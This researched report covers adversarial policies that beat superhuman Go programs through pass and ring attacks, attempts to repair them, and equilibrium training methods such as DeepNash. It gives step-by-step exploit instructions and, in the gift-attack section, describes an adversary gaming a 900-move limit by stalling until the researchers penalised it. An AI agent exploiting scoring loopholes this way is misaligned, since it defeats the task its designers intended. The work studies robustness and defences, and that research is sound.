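The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres, which is 0.13% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and on average predicted a win by about 135 points, even though it was one move from losing by about 86.

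Even untrained opponents could exploit early passing. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random.

A little search stopped this adversary. When KataGo used eight visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Simulating KataGo's search exactly raised its win rate to 88%, but it could not win once KataGo used 32 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper on the same attack, had reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. The lower figures come from later tests, which the researchers ran with settings closer to those of real matches.

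They also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. With 2,048 visits a move, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, so the rule weakened it only slightly.

The patch created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, neither side wants to move, because whoever moves first loses stones. The correct choice is to pass, which the patched KataGo often couldn't do. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up such positions repeatedly. This adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo.

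### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated their method against the patched program, again starting from a random network. The new adversary found a different way to win. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the attack to general readers, gives instructions that a strong human player can follow:

1. Build a small group, with barely enough space to survive, inside an area that KataGo controls.
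2. Let KataGo surround it. The surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to KataGo's other groups.
4. Fill the ring's liberties. KataGo usually plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring.

The adversary does much the same, except that its inner stones usually look dead. An expert on the team analysed one typical game. The adversary opened so badly that before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started the inner group, and from about move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring of KataGo stones around that group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find, but it didn't, and losing the ring decided the game.

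The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. Even so, KataGo was examining nearly 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so this setting is impractical for normal play.

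In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points, and so are most of its losses. It gives up most of the board while it sets up the ring, so it has little left if the capture fails. It also needs space, and it won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

This attack took much more compute than the first. Training used about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained for about half as long won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but most of the compute went to choosing KataGo's moves, because KataGo ran long searches in every game of the later training stages.

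Partway through training, before settling on rings, the adversary won by surrounding large groups with few liberties, whether or not they formed a ring. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo's weaknesses in judging large groups therefore went beyond rings, but only the ring attack worked reliably against search.

### Why more search was not enough

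Unlimited search would solve Go, so enough search must defeat any attack. To see how much KataGo needed, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had played these games with 1,600 visits a move. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

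The fully trained adversary was harder to stop. The expert selected five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits for each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

This is partly because the adversary learned to set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, it captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier version's wins against KataGo with less search. The longer the gap, the further ahead KataGo has to look to reach a position that its network judges correctly. The number of possible continuations grows very quickly with each extra move, so the adversary can offset a large increase in search by making the trap slightly longer.

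### What happened inside the network

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, long after KataGo could have saved it. In some games, the estimate first swings wildly between winning and losing. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to find out where the misjudgement arises. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were safe or which move was best. Correct evaluations of the two positions would have been almost identical, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

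KataGo's network processes the board in about 40 successive layers, each producing board-sized grids of numbers called channels. Up to layer 25, the channels were fairly similar for the two positions. In layer 26, a few channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position the researchers had built by hand. They did not react when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken.

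The researchers also compared the original network with a later one that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions, and the largest differences were again in these channels. This links the channels to the weakness but does not show that they cause it. The researchers think the error may start earlier in the network. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects the network counts a ring's liberties more than once.

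### Beginners, experts and other programs

The adversaries that beat KataGo are weak Go players. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, tested their general strength by playing both. According to the project's *Human games* page, he beat the ring adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary twice by more than 250 points. The team also let the public play the ring adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

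The adversaries were at some disadvantage in these games because their search modeled the human opponent as KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of the human would have helped much, since the attacks carried over poorly even between versions of KataGo.

The researchers next tried the ring adversary on two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, although its search still assumed it was playing KataGo. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers points out that a player who won even 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would normally be among the best 250 in the world. A beginner would be expected to win none. The adversary won these games by capturing rings, so the other programs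 had the same weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, then studied the adversary's games and tried the method without a computer's help. On the KGS Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot run by people outside the team. It was the strongest bot available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He even beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

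Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had, probably because he understood the idea and could adapt it to an opponent that played differently. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a Chinese program. The weakness is therefore a general pattern that people can recognise and use, not a sequence of moves that confuses one network.

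### One layer from beginner to champion

Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that such cycles become rare among strong players, and Wang and colleagues present this result as evidence against applying the hypothesis to programs like KataGo.

In the layered version of the hypothesis, every policy beats all those in lower layers, so a cycle can occur only within a single layer. The adversary, KataGo and the amateur must therefore be in the same layer. Strictly, the definition applies to deterministic policies, while people and programs vary their play. But the results are so one-sided that fixing every random choice in advance would usually produce the same cycle.

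Many other players must also belong to this layer. A professional who beats the amateur and loses to KataGo cannot be in a layer below the amateur's or above KataGo's. Because the amateur and KataGo share a layer, the professional must be in it too. This single layer therefore contains nearly the whole range of human skill, from a novice to the world champion. If Go has layers of this kind, they are wide at KataGo's level.

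A cycle also occurs among programs alone. Late in its training, the pass adversary beat the strongest KataGo network in nearly every game but won only about 22% of its games against an older, weaker one. None of the three programs used KataGo's search, so this cycle is weaker evidence about play at the highest level.

Defenders of the spinning top hypothesis can reasonably reply that it describes all the possible strategies in a game, not where a particular trained network belongs among them. KataGo is much better than any human, but both may be far from perfect play, in the wide part of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training can produce highly exploitable strategies, citing exploits that people found in OpenAI Five. Their looser version, based on Nash clusters, also allows a single strong policy to lose to one from a weaker cluster.

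The reply saves the hypothesis but makes it much less useful for training. Czarnecki and colleagues had used it to explain why simple self-play was enough in Go. They assumed that the programs were roughly the best agents possible, and so had only the narrow top of the game to explore. But KataGo, which has the same basic design, loses to a beginner's strategy. If an agent can beat every professional and still be in the wide middle, its strength against people does not show that it doesn't need a varied population of opponents.

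In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, non-transitivity was highest between ratings of 1300 and 1700. This fits the idea that it decreases among the strongest players, but all the games were between people, and none included a trained adversary.

### Rules, access and the word "superhuman"

The first complaint about the work was about the rules. A commenter on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the pass attack, objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, because the players would have removed the dead stones. The commenter later added that the matter was less clear-cut.

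Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo receives the rules as part of its input and had trained on this rule set at least as often as on any other. They had also switched off the optional features that make it pass more like a human player. The objection limits how much the pass attack matters in practice, because people rarely use such scoring, but it does not affect the ring attack, which wins by capturing stones and would win under any normal rules. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's summary of the work, describes the ring attack as the substantial vulnerability.

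Another complaint is that the attacker had too much help. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a commenter compares Pelrine's wins to beating chess champion Magnus Carlsen after querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times. Whether the person or the computer won would then be debatable. The essay's author answers that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that a player who has learned an idea and can apply it in new positions deserves credit for the win.

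KataGo's exploitability does not depend on who gets credit for finding the weakness, because a best response is by definition chosen with full knowledge of the opponent. KataGo is also open-source, so anyone can run a copy and train against it. But how hard the weakness is to find does affect how much to worry about it. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited rings before their program did. After that, Pelrine needed only game records to learn the strategy, and he could beat programs that the adversary had never trained against. Keeping a network secret therefore does not make it safe if attackers can study a similar one.

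People also disagree about whether a program that loses to this method counts as superhuman. Adam Gleave, who led the project, told Scientific American that the team now prefers the term "typically superhuman". In the same article, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both descriptions seem right, and they reflect the difference between win rate and exploitability. A world champion also has weaknesses, but no one knows of any that a beginner could exploit.

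The evidence for KataGo's average-case strength is indirect. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version becomes superhuman at around 128 visits a move, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 points above the best human's. They inferred these figures from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals and a chain of matches between programs, not from games between KataGo and champions. As they acknowledge, the calculation assumes that strength is transitive at high levels of play. That is probably a fair approximation for programs that play ordinary Go, but it fails for the adversary, whose wins against KataGo would give it a rating far above any professional's.

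## 2022 to 2026: attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began training it to handle the ring attack in December 2022. His repair stopped the original adversary, but researchers then trained a new adversary that beat the repaired program. Over the next two years, they also trained new adversaries that beat every other defence they tested.

### Ring positions in self-play

KataGo rarely builds large rings around its opponent's stones when it plays itself, so ordinary self-play gives the network few rings to learn from. Wu wrote ring positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo played these games out as usual, and the network learned from the results which side each ring had favoured. Online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too. The share of games started from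 these positions eventually grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary's win rate fell sharply, but only after several hundred million training steps. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the KataGo network of May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against this adversary. The unrepaired network had lost all 1,000 of its games without search.

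Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings of stones, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner. The extra training took about 1,155 V100 GPU days, roughly half the compute used to train the original adversary.

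### Three standards for a repaired program

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability, so Tseng and colleagues needed other ways to judge whether a defence had worked. They proposed three.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through blunders that a person would have avoided. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand the program's position to an ordinarily skilled player at any moment. The program fails if that player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer chooses the moment because the player cannot be expected to foresee where the program will go wrong. KataGo fails whenever it loses a ring of stones, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the small group inside the ring.

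Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games against the victim and uses no more computation per move than the victim does. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this figure, since an untried attack may need less computation. A copy of the victim would win half its games against the victim, so an adversary that wins half the time never needs more training computation than the victim did.

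Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the victim needs much more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat that copy, then more search is an inefficient way to correct the mistake.

### Seven attacks on three defences

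Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's repair and two defences of their own: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. They trained the adversaries with Wang and colleagues' method and gave them 600 visits a move.

The table shows how often each adversary won at different settings of the victim's search. The computation column compares the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train its victim. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

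| Victim | Adversary | Computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
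| Transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

All but the gift adversary won by capturing rings.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary, before it had converged on forming rings. They did this to encourage exploration, and the gift adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings.

The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. But most Go rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position, and here that rule blocks the recapture. The adversary has arranged the position so that the exchange revives one of its dead groups, which is disastrous for KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones would not have helped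 KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers estimate this network becomes superhuman. Longer searches weakened the attack more than they weakened the ring attacks. The adversary did well only against recent KataGo networks, but Wu later found that older ones also misjudge its positions.

During training, the adversary also exploited a loophole in the researchers' setup by using repeated captures to prolong many games until they reached a 900-move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but would have been lost if play had continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as defeats for the adversary, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The adversary stopped stalling when they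 made the penalty for stalling larger than the penalty for the worst possible ordinary defeat.

### A larger ring

The ring adversary of December 2023 trained for several months against KataGo networks, switching to newer ones as they came out. It built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's repair had left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to play more precisely.

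In February 2024, Wu added positions from the ring adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200 games.

The researchers then resumed training the May 2023 adversary, this time against the newest network of the same type. After 293 V100 days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the KataGo network, it learned to build a bigger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games even when its opponent searched with 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because games against such long searches required so much compute.

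This adversary also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of those games, while the adversary trained for that network won 27%. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it was trained on, but it was therefore already weak to larger ones before Wu's additions in February, and those additions did not remove the weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

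Wu's repair used only a small share of KataGo's training games, and he has to keep the program strong at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for safety. They started from the unrepaired KataGo and the original ring adversary and repeated two steps:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levels off.
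2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary further until it wins most of its games at a chosen search setting or uses up its budget.

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training to beat, but rarely 100%. With 16 visits or more, it usually also beat all the earlier adversaries. Each adversary beat the earlier victims.

So the two sides were not cycling through the same strategies, as an agent does when it trains only against the latest version of its opponent. The victims' training data still included the games from every earlier round, which probably helped them remember the old attacks. Fictitious play and PSRO protect against forgetting, which was not the problem here. The ninth victim could beat all nine adversaries that it and its predecessors had trained against, but at 65,536 visits it still lost 42% of its games to the next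 one.

All the adversaries captured rings of stones, but they differed mainly in where the ring was and what they built inside it. The second-round adversary built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth-round one usually built a small diamond of stones. In the middle rounds, the adversary claimed territory first and let the victim invade it, so that the invading stones formed the ring. People would hardly notice most of these differences, and someone who knows how to stop one of the attacks can almost certainly stop them all.

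The training also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The unrepaired KataGo won 66% of its games against the ninth victim when both used 4,096 visits. In principle, Go doesn't require this trade-off, since a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit.

### Adversaries from outside the sequence

A real attacker would not have access to the eight intermediate victims, so the researchers also trained two adversaries directly against the final victim. Like the gift adversary, one of them started from a version that did not yet capture rings, but it still learned to capture them.

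This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that they have only one liberty left. Meanwhile it gets the victim to build a long ring that contains "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. Normally an opponent cannot cut a bamboo joint, because if it plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays on the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to cut. The victim fills the gap as usual, but this takes the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures everything. The victim could have saved itself by capturing any of several stones in atari.

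The atari adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, and 13% even when it did no searching. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. The other outside adversary passes for its first few moves before building a ring, and it also won most games at 512 visits and few at 4,096.

The ninth victim is fairly robust against these two adversaries by the standard of search, because it can beat them when given more search. It is not robust by the human standard, because an amateur would not fill in the ring's last liberty. Its success against these two at 4,096 visits also does not show that more search makes it safe, since the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the victim at the same setting.

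### Why the attacks took 18 times the computation

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The ratio was much higher in the fourth round, when the adversary took 1,195 days and the victim took 8.

The victim has the easier job because it is already a strong Go player and the frozen adversary repeats the same kind of trap. In the first round, the victim's win rate stopped rising after 14 of the 61 V100 GPU-days the researchers gave it for training.

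The adversary has to find a trap that the victim has not yet learned to avoid, and it learns little while it keeps losing. In the fourth round, the researchers moved the adversary up to a victim searching with 64 visits, but it won only 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. They had to start again at 4 visits and work upwards, and they think they could have saved 420 V100 days by starting that way. Even a successful adversary takes more compute to train as the victim's searches get longer.

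The compute this required also limited the defence. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries trained only against victims using 64 visits or fewer, so the last four victims trained against adversaries that had learned to beat only short searches. With more compute, the same method might have produced a safer program.

A defender who uses this method must also train the adversaries, while an attacker needs only one that works, so the ratio does not mean that defenders have the advantage. The figure also includes 1,005 days for the ninth-round adversary, which no victim trained against. Without those days, the ratio is about 15 to 1.

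Tseng and colleagues are hopeful because each defence takes little compute. If a victim can learn to stop any known attack this easily, training against enough different attacks might eventually stop them all. They recommend looking for ways to produce adversaries with less compute, and for training methods that let a victim learn more from each one.

Some evidence suggests that attacks were getting harder. The original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at 256 visits and then improved rapidly at higher visit counts. The atari adversary won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after only 500 V100 days, sooner than the original did, but then stalled and never did well at 4,096 visits. No adversary playing a repaired network has matched the original's 97% win rate at that visit count. But the larger-ring adversary needed only 293 extra V100 days because it built on earlier attacks,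 and future attackers can do the same.

### A different kind of network

Every Go program that people had beaten with the ring attack seems to have used a convolutional network, although two, Golaxy and FineArt, are closed-source. Each layer of such a network calculates the numbers at a point on the board only from the numbers at nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups.

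To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which every point can draw on every other point within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 V100 days. At 512 visits, the program lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played the program before. After further training, the adversary won 78% of its games against the program at 65,536 visits.

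At that setting the transformer was strong but perhaps not superhuman. It won two of three games against professionals. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, calls it superhuman, while the *Vision transformer* page on the project's website describes it as "just shy" of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

Training the adversary that beat the transformer took nearly five times as much computation as training the transformer itself, although most of that went into the original adversary. Adapting it to the transformer took about 409 V100 days. The result is therefore weak evidence against the transformer if robustness is judged by the training computation an attack needs, but much stronger evidence if it is judged by human standards, because an amateur could have dealt with the rings that beat the transformer.

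Combining convolutional and transformer layers may do better than using either alone. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They took 24 openings that already contained a ring from KataGo's games against the original adversary, and had the adversary play each one 30 times against their network. The adversary won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair also did well against the original adversary, but retraining raised that adversary's win rate to 47%.

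### What causes the flaw

The transformer experiment shows that a program can have the flaw without a convolutional network, but not that the type of network is irrelevant. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. The convolutional explanation was already incomplete, because KataGo misjudged rings even though its network could combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Wu describes this ability as one of his earliest changes to AlphaZero's design in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

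Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but the experiment by Ju and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that self-play in particular is the cause. They trained their networks for the full-sized board to imitate a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the purely convolutional network still lost 70.4% of its games from the ring openings. The comparison with KataGo is rough, because this network was a much weaker player and started with the ring already in place. Large rings are rare in human games too, so if the two kinds of training share a defect, it is probably that they provide too few rings.

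Wu also blames a lack of examples, but only in part. In the interview with Go Magic, he describes a rule of thumb that can fail. The two enclosed points that make a group safe are called eyes, and an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a group that forms a ring, two eyes that look false by this test can keep the whole group alive. The rule works so well on ordinary groups that training does little to make a network learn a better one, and the network then applies the same rule to rings.

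Wu says people also make this mistake but usually understand the exception after a few examples. Neural networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. The number of variations is enormous because the outcome of a race to capture depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are and how many groups are involved.

The failed repairs support him on this point. If the only problem were a lack of rings in training, the victims in the nine-round experiment should have been safe, since 18% of their training games were against an adversary that built rings. They learned to handle those rings but lost to slightly different ones. Both explanations are probably right about different things. So many separately built programs had the flaw because rings are rare in normal play, and repairs have not lasted because networks generalise poorly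 from the rings they see.

Training a Go program with PSRO, or with the equilibrium-seeking method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, and then attacking it with a new adversary could help to separate these causes. Tseng and colleagues suggest that either method might discover strategies like the ring attack during training and remove the weakness without human help. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

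The amount of compute required may be one reason. The original ring adversary took 2,223 V100 days to train from scratch, so training 20 such opponents would take about twice as much compute as training the KataGo network it beat. Training new opponents from earlier ones takes less, an average of 568 V100 days each in the nine-round experiment, but the resulting opponents may be more alike. All nine of those adversaries attacked rings, and none found the gift attack.

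### Defences that update during use

All these attacks rely on a victim that stays the same while the adversary practises. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim keep learning while an adversary is learning to beat it. Libratus's nightly repairs during its 2017 poker match were a defence of this kind.

Nobody has tested such a defence in Go, but the history of KataGo offers some hints. The ring adversary of late 2023 succeeded despite training against 17 successive KataGo networks, released about a week apart on average, but those networks were not learning from its games. Once Wu added its positions to KataGo's training, it almost stopped winning. A program that learned from an adversary's games while the adversary was still weak might prevent it from ever learning to win. The 2024 adversary also took much less training than the 2023 one, although Tseng and colleagues attribute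 this mainly to the earlier adversary's long training schedule and narrow choice of attack, rather than to a difference between the victims.

This defence would do little to protect KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy that does not update and train against it. It would do more for a program that its owner keeps secret, although attackers could still practise on a similar one. The team's Go expert has also learned to carry out some of the newer attacks by hand.

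### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network that lost to the larger ring appears to be the latest version of KataGo that anyone has publicly tested with a newly trained adversary. It had been trained on ring positions for 1.4 years. A larger type of network came out the same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required updating their modified version of KataGo's software.

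KataGo has continued to improve. As of July 2026, the strongest reliably rated network on its training page was an even larger one, which a contributor and the company ZhiziGo had released in April. KataGo's May 2026 release notes describe experimental support for training transformers. By early August, the project had released a major transformer design, according to *Transformers are here* by the analysis service AI Sensei. AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it sells analysis based on these networks and gives no results for rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was far less developed than these, so its defeat does not show how they would do.

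The ratings on KataGo's training page cannot settle the question either, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks, and two networks that both misjudge rings are unlikely to build them. Wu told Go Magic, in the same undated interview, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because he expects there will always be some unusual combination of a large enough ring and other complications that the network gets wrong.

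## 2022 to 2026: equilibrium training without a population

DeepNash plays the board game Stratego, and Tseng and colleagues suggested trying its training method in Go. The program learns without exploiters or a population of past opponents. It plays only against itself and is penalized when its policy differs from a reference policy. In games with hidden information, this penalty can make the agent settle near an equilibrium instead of circling it.

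### Why self-play can circle an equilibrium

An agent that switches to an exact best response at every step jumps from rock to paper to scissors. Neural networks change more gradually, and a simple model of gradual learning is the replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory. If π(a) is the probability of move a, and Q(a) is that move's average score against the opponent's current policy, then

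rate of change of π(a) = π(a) · [Q(a) − the policy's average score].

Moves that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer.

Suppose the earlier player, who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, learns this way against a copy of itself. Against the copy, paper gains 0.3 per game on average, while rock loses 0.1 and scissors loses 0.2, so the player shifts towards paper. Scissors then starts to do well, and later rock does.

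These swings never die down. The three average scores always add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities stays constant. That product starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, but at equilibrium it would be 1/27, or about 0.037. The player's strategy therefore follows a closed loop, and its exploitability moves between about 0.15 and 0.30. A program that learns in separate steps does worse, because each step slightly overshoots and widens the loop.

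Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a broad family of learning rules has this problem in zero-sum games. From almost any starting point, play returns infinitely often to arbitrarily close to where it began. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with hidden information and several moves, such as poker. The result applies when the equilibrium gives every move some probability.

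The average policy over many cycles does approach equilibrium, as in fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation. But averaging neural networks is difficult. Perolat and colleagues point out that the two memories in neural fictitious self-play were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. They wanted the latest policy to converge so that they wouldn't need an average.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

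Their solution changes the score that the agent learns from. When the player makes move a and the opponent makes move b, the player receives

score of a against b − η · log(π(a)/μ(a)) + η · log(π′(b)/μ′(b)).

Here π and π′ are the two players' current policies, μ and μ′ are their reference policies, and η sets the size of the penalty. A player's reward is reduced for a move that its current policy makes more likely than its reference policy does, and increased for a move that its current policy makes less likely. The last term makes the opposite change to the other player's reward, so the game remains zero-sum.

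Suppose η is 0.2 and the reference policy plays each move a third of the time. The biased player's reward then falls by 0.08 whenever it plays rock and rises by 0.10 whenever it plays scissors. These adjustments always push the player back towards the reference, so each swing is smaller than the last. Perolat and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium of the penalised game shrinks exponentially, and faster when η is larger.

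The learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied also include a "regularisation" term, which discourages extreme policies. Those rules count the term once, against a running total of past scores, whereas the penalty here applies in every round.

### Moving the reference

In most games the penalty pulls the agent away from equilibrium. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is an exception when the reference policy plays each move equally often, because that policy happens to be the equilibrium. In the earlier variant where a win with rock is worth 2 points, the same reference policy and η = 0.2 make the player settle at about 29% rock, 49% paper and 22% scissors, instead of the equilibrium's 25%, 50% and 25%. A best response wins 0.065 points a game against this policy. Raising η to 1 makes learning more stable but doubles the player's loss to 0.13 points a game.

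The bias remains as long as the penalty and the reference stay the same. Perolat and colleagues remove it by training the agent until its policy settles, making that policy the new reference, and training again. The penalty then pulls the agent towards a policy that is closer to equilibrium than the previous reference. The table shows three rounds in this version of the game, with η = 0.2.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
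|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| 1 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 22.4% | 0.065 |
| 2 | 24.9% | 51.1% | 24.0% | 0.013 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.008 |

They prove that this sequence converges to an equilibrium if every equilibrium of the game gives every available move some probability, and conjecture that it also converges in other cases. Stratego almost certainly fails the condition, since some of its moves are plain blunders. The proof also assumes that the agent solves each round exactly, which a neural network does not do.

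In Leduc poker, the researchers also tried keeping the reference fixed and gradually reducing the penalty. This gave an exploitability of 0.05, slightly better than the 0.06 of neural fictitious self-play, but training could diverge if the penalty became too small. Moving the reference worked even with a very large penalty, so the choice of η mattered less.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's move probabilities directly and are standard in single-agent learning, also have some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that such a method converges in self-play in games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one, and that policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised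 game.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. When a piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. There are more than 10^33 ways to arrange one side's pieces, whereas a hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands. The search methods that worked in poker keep track of every hand an opponent might hold, so they are impractical in Stratego.

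*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which DeepMind trained with the penalised score and a moving reference. One network learned both to arrange the pieces and to move them, entirely from self-play, and it did not search ahead. The researchers set η to 0.2 and blended in each new reference gradually, because a sudden change would have disrupted learning.

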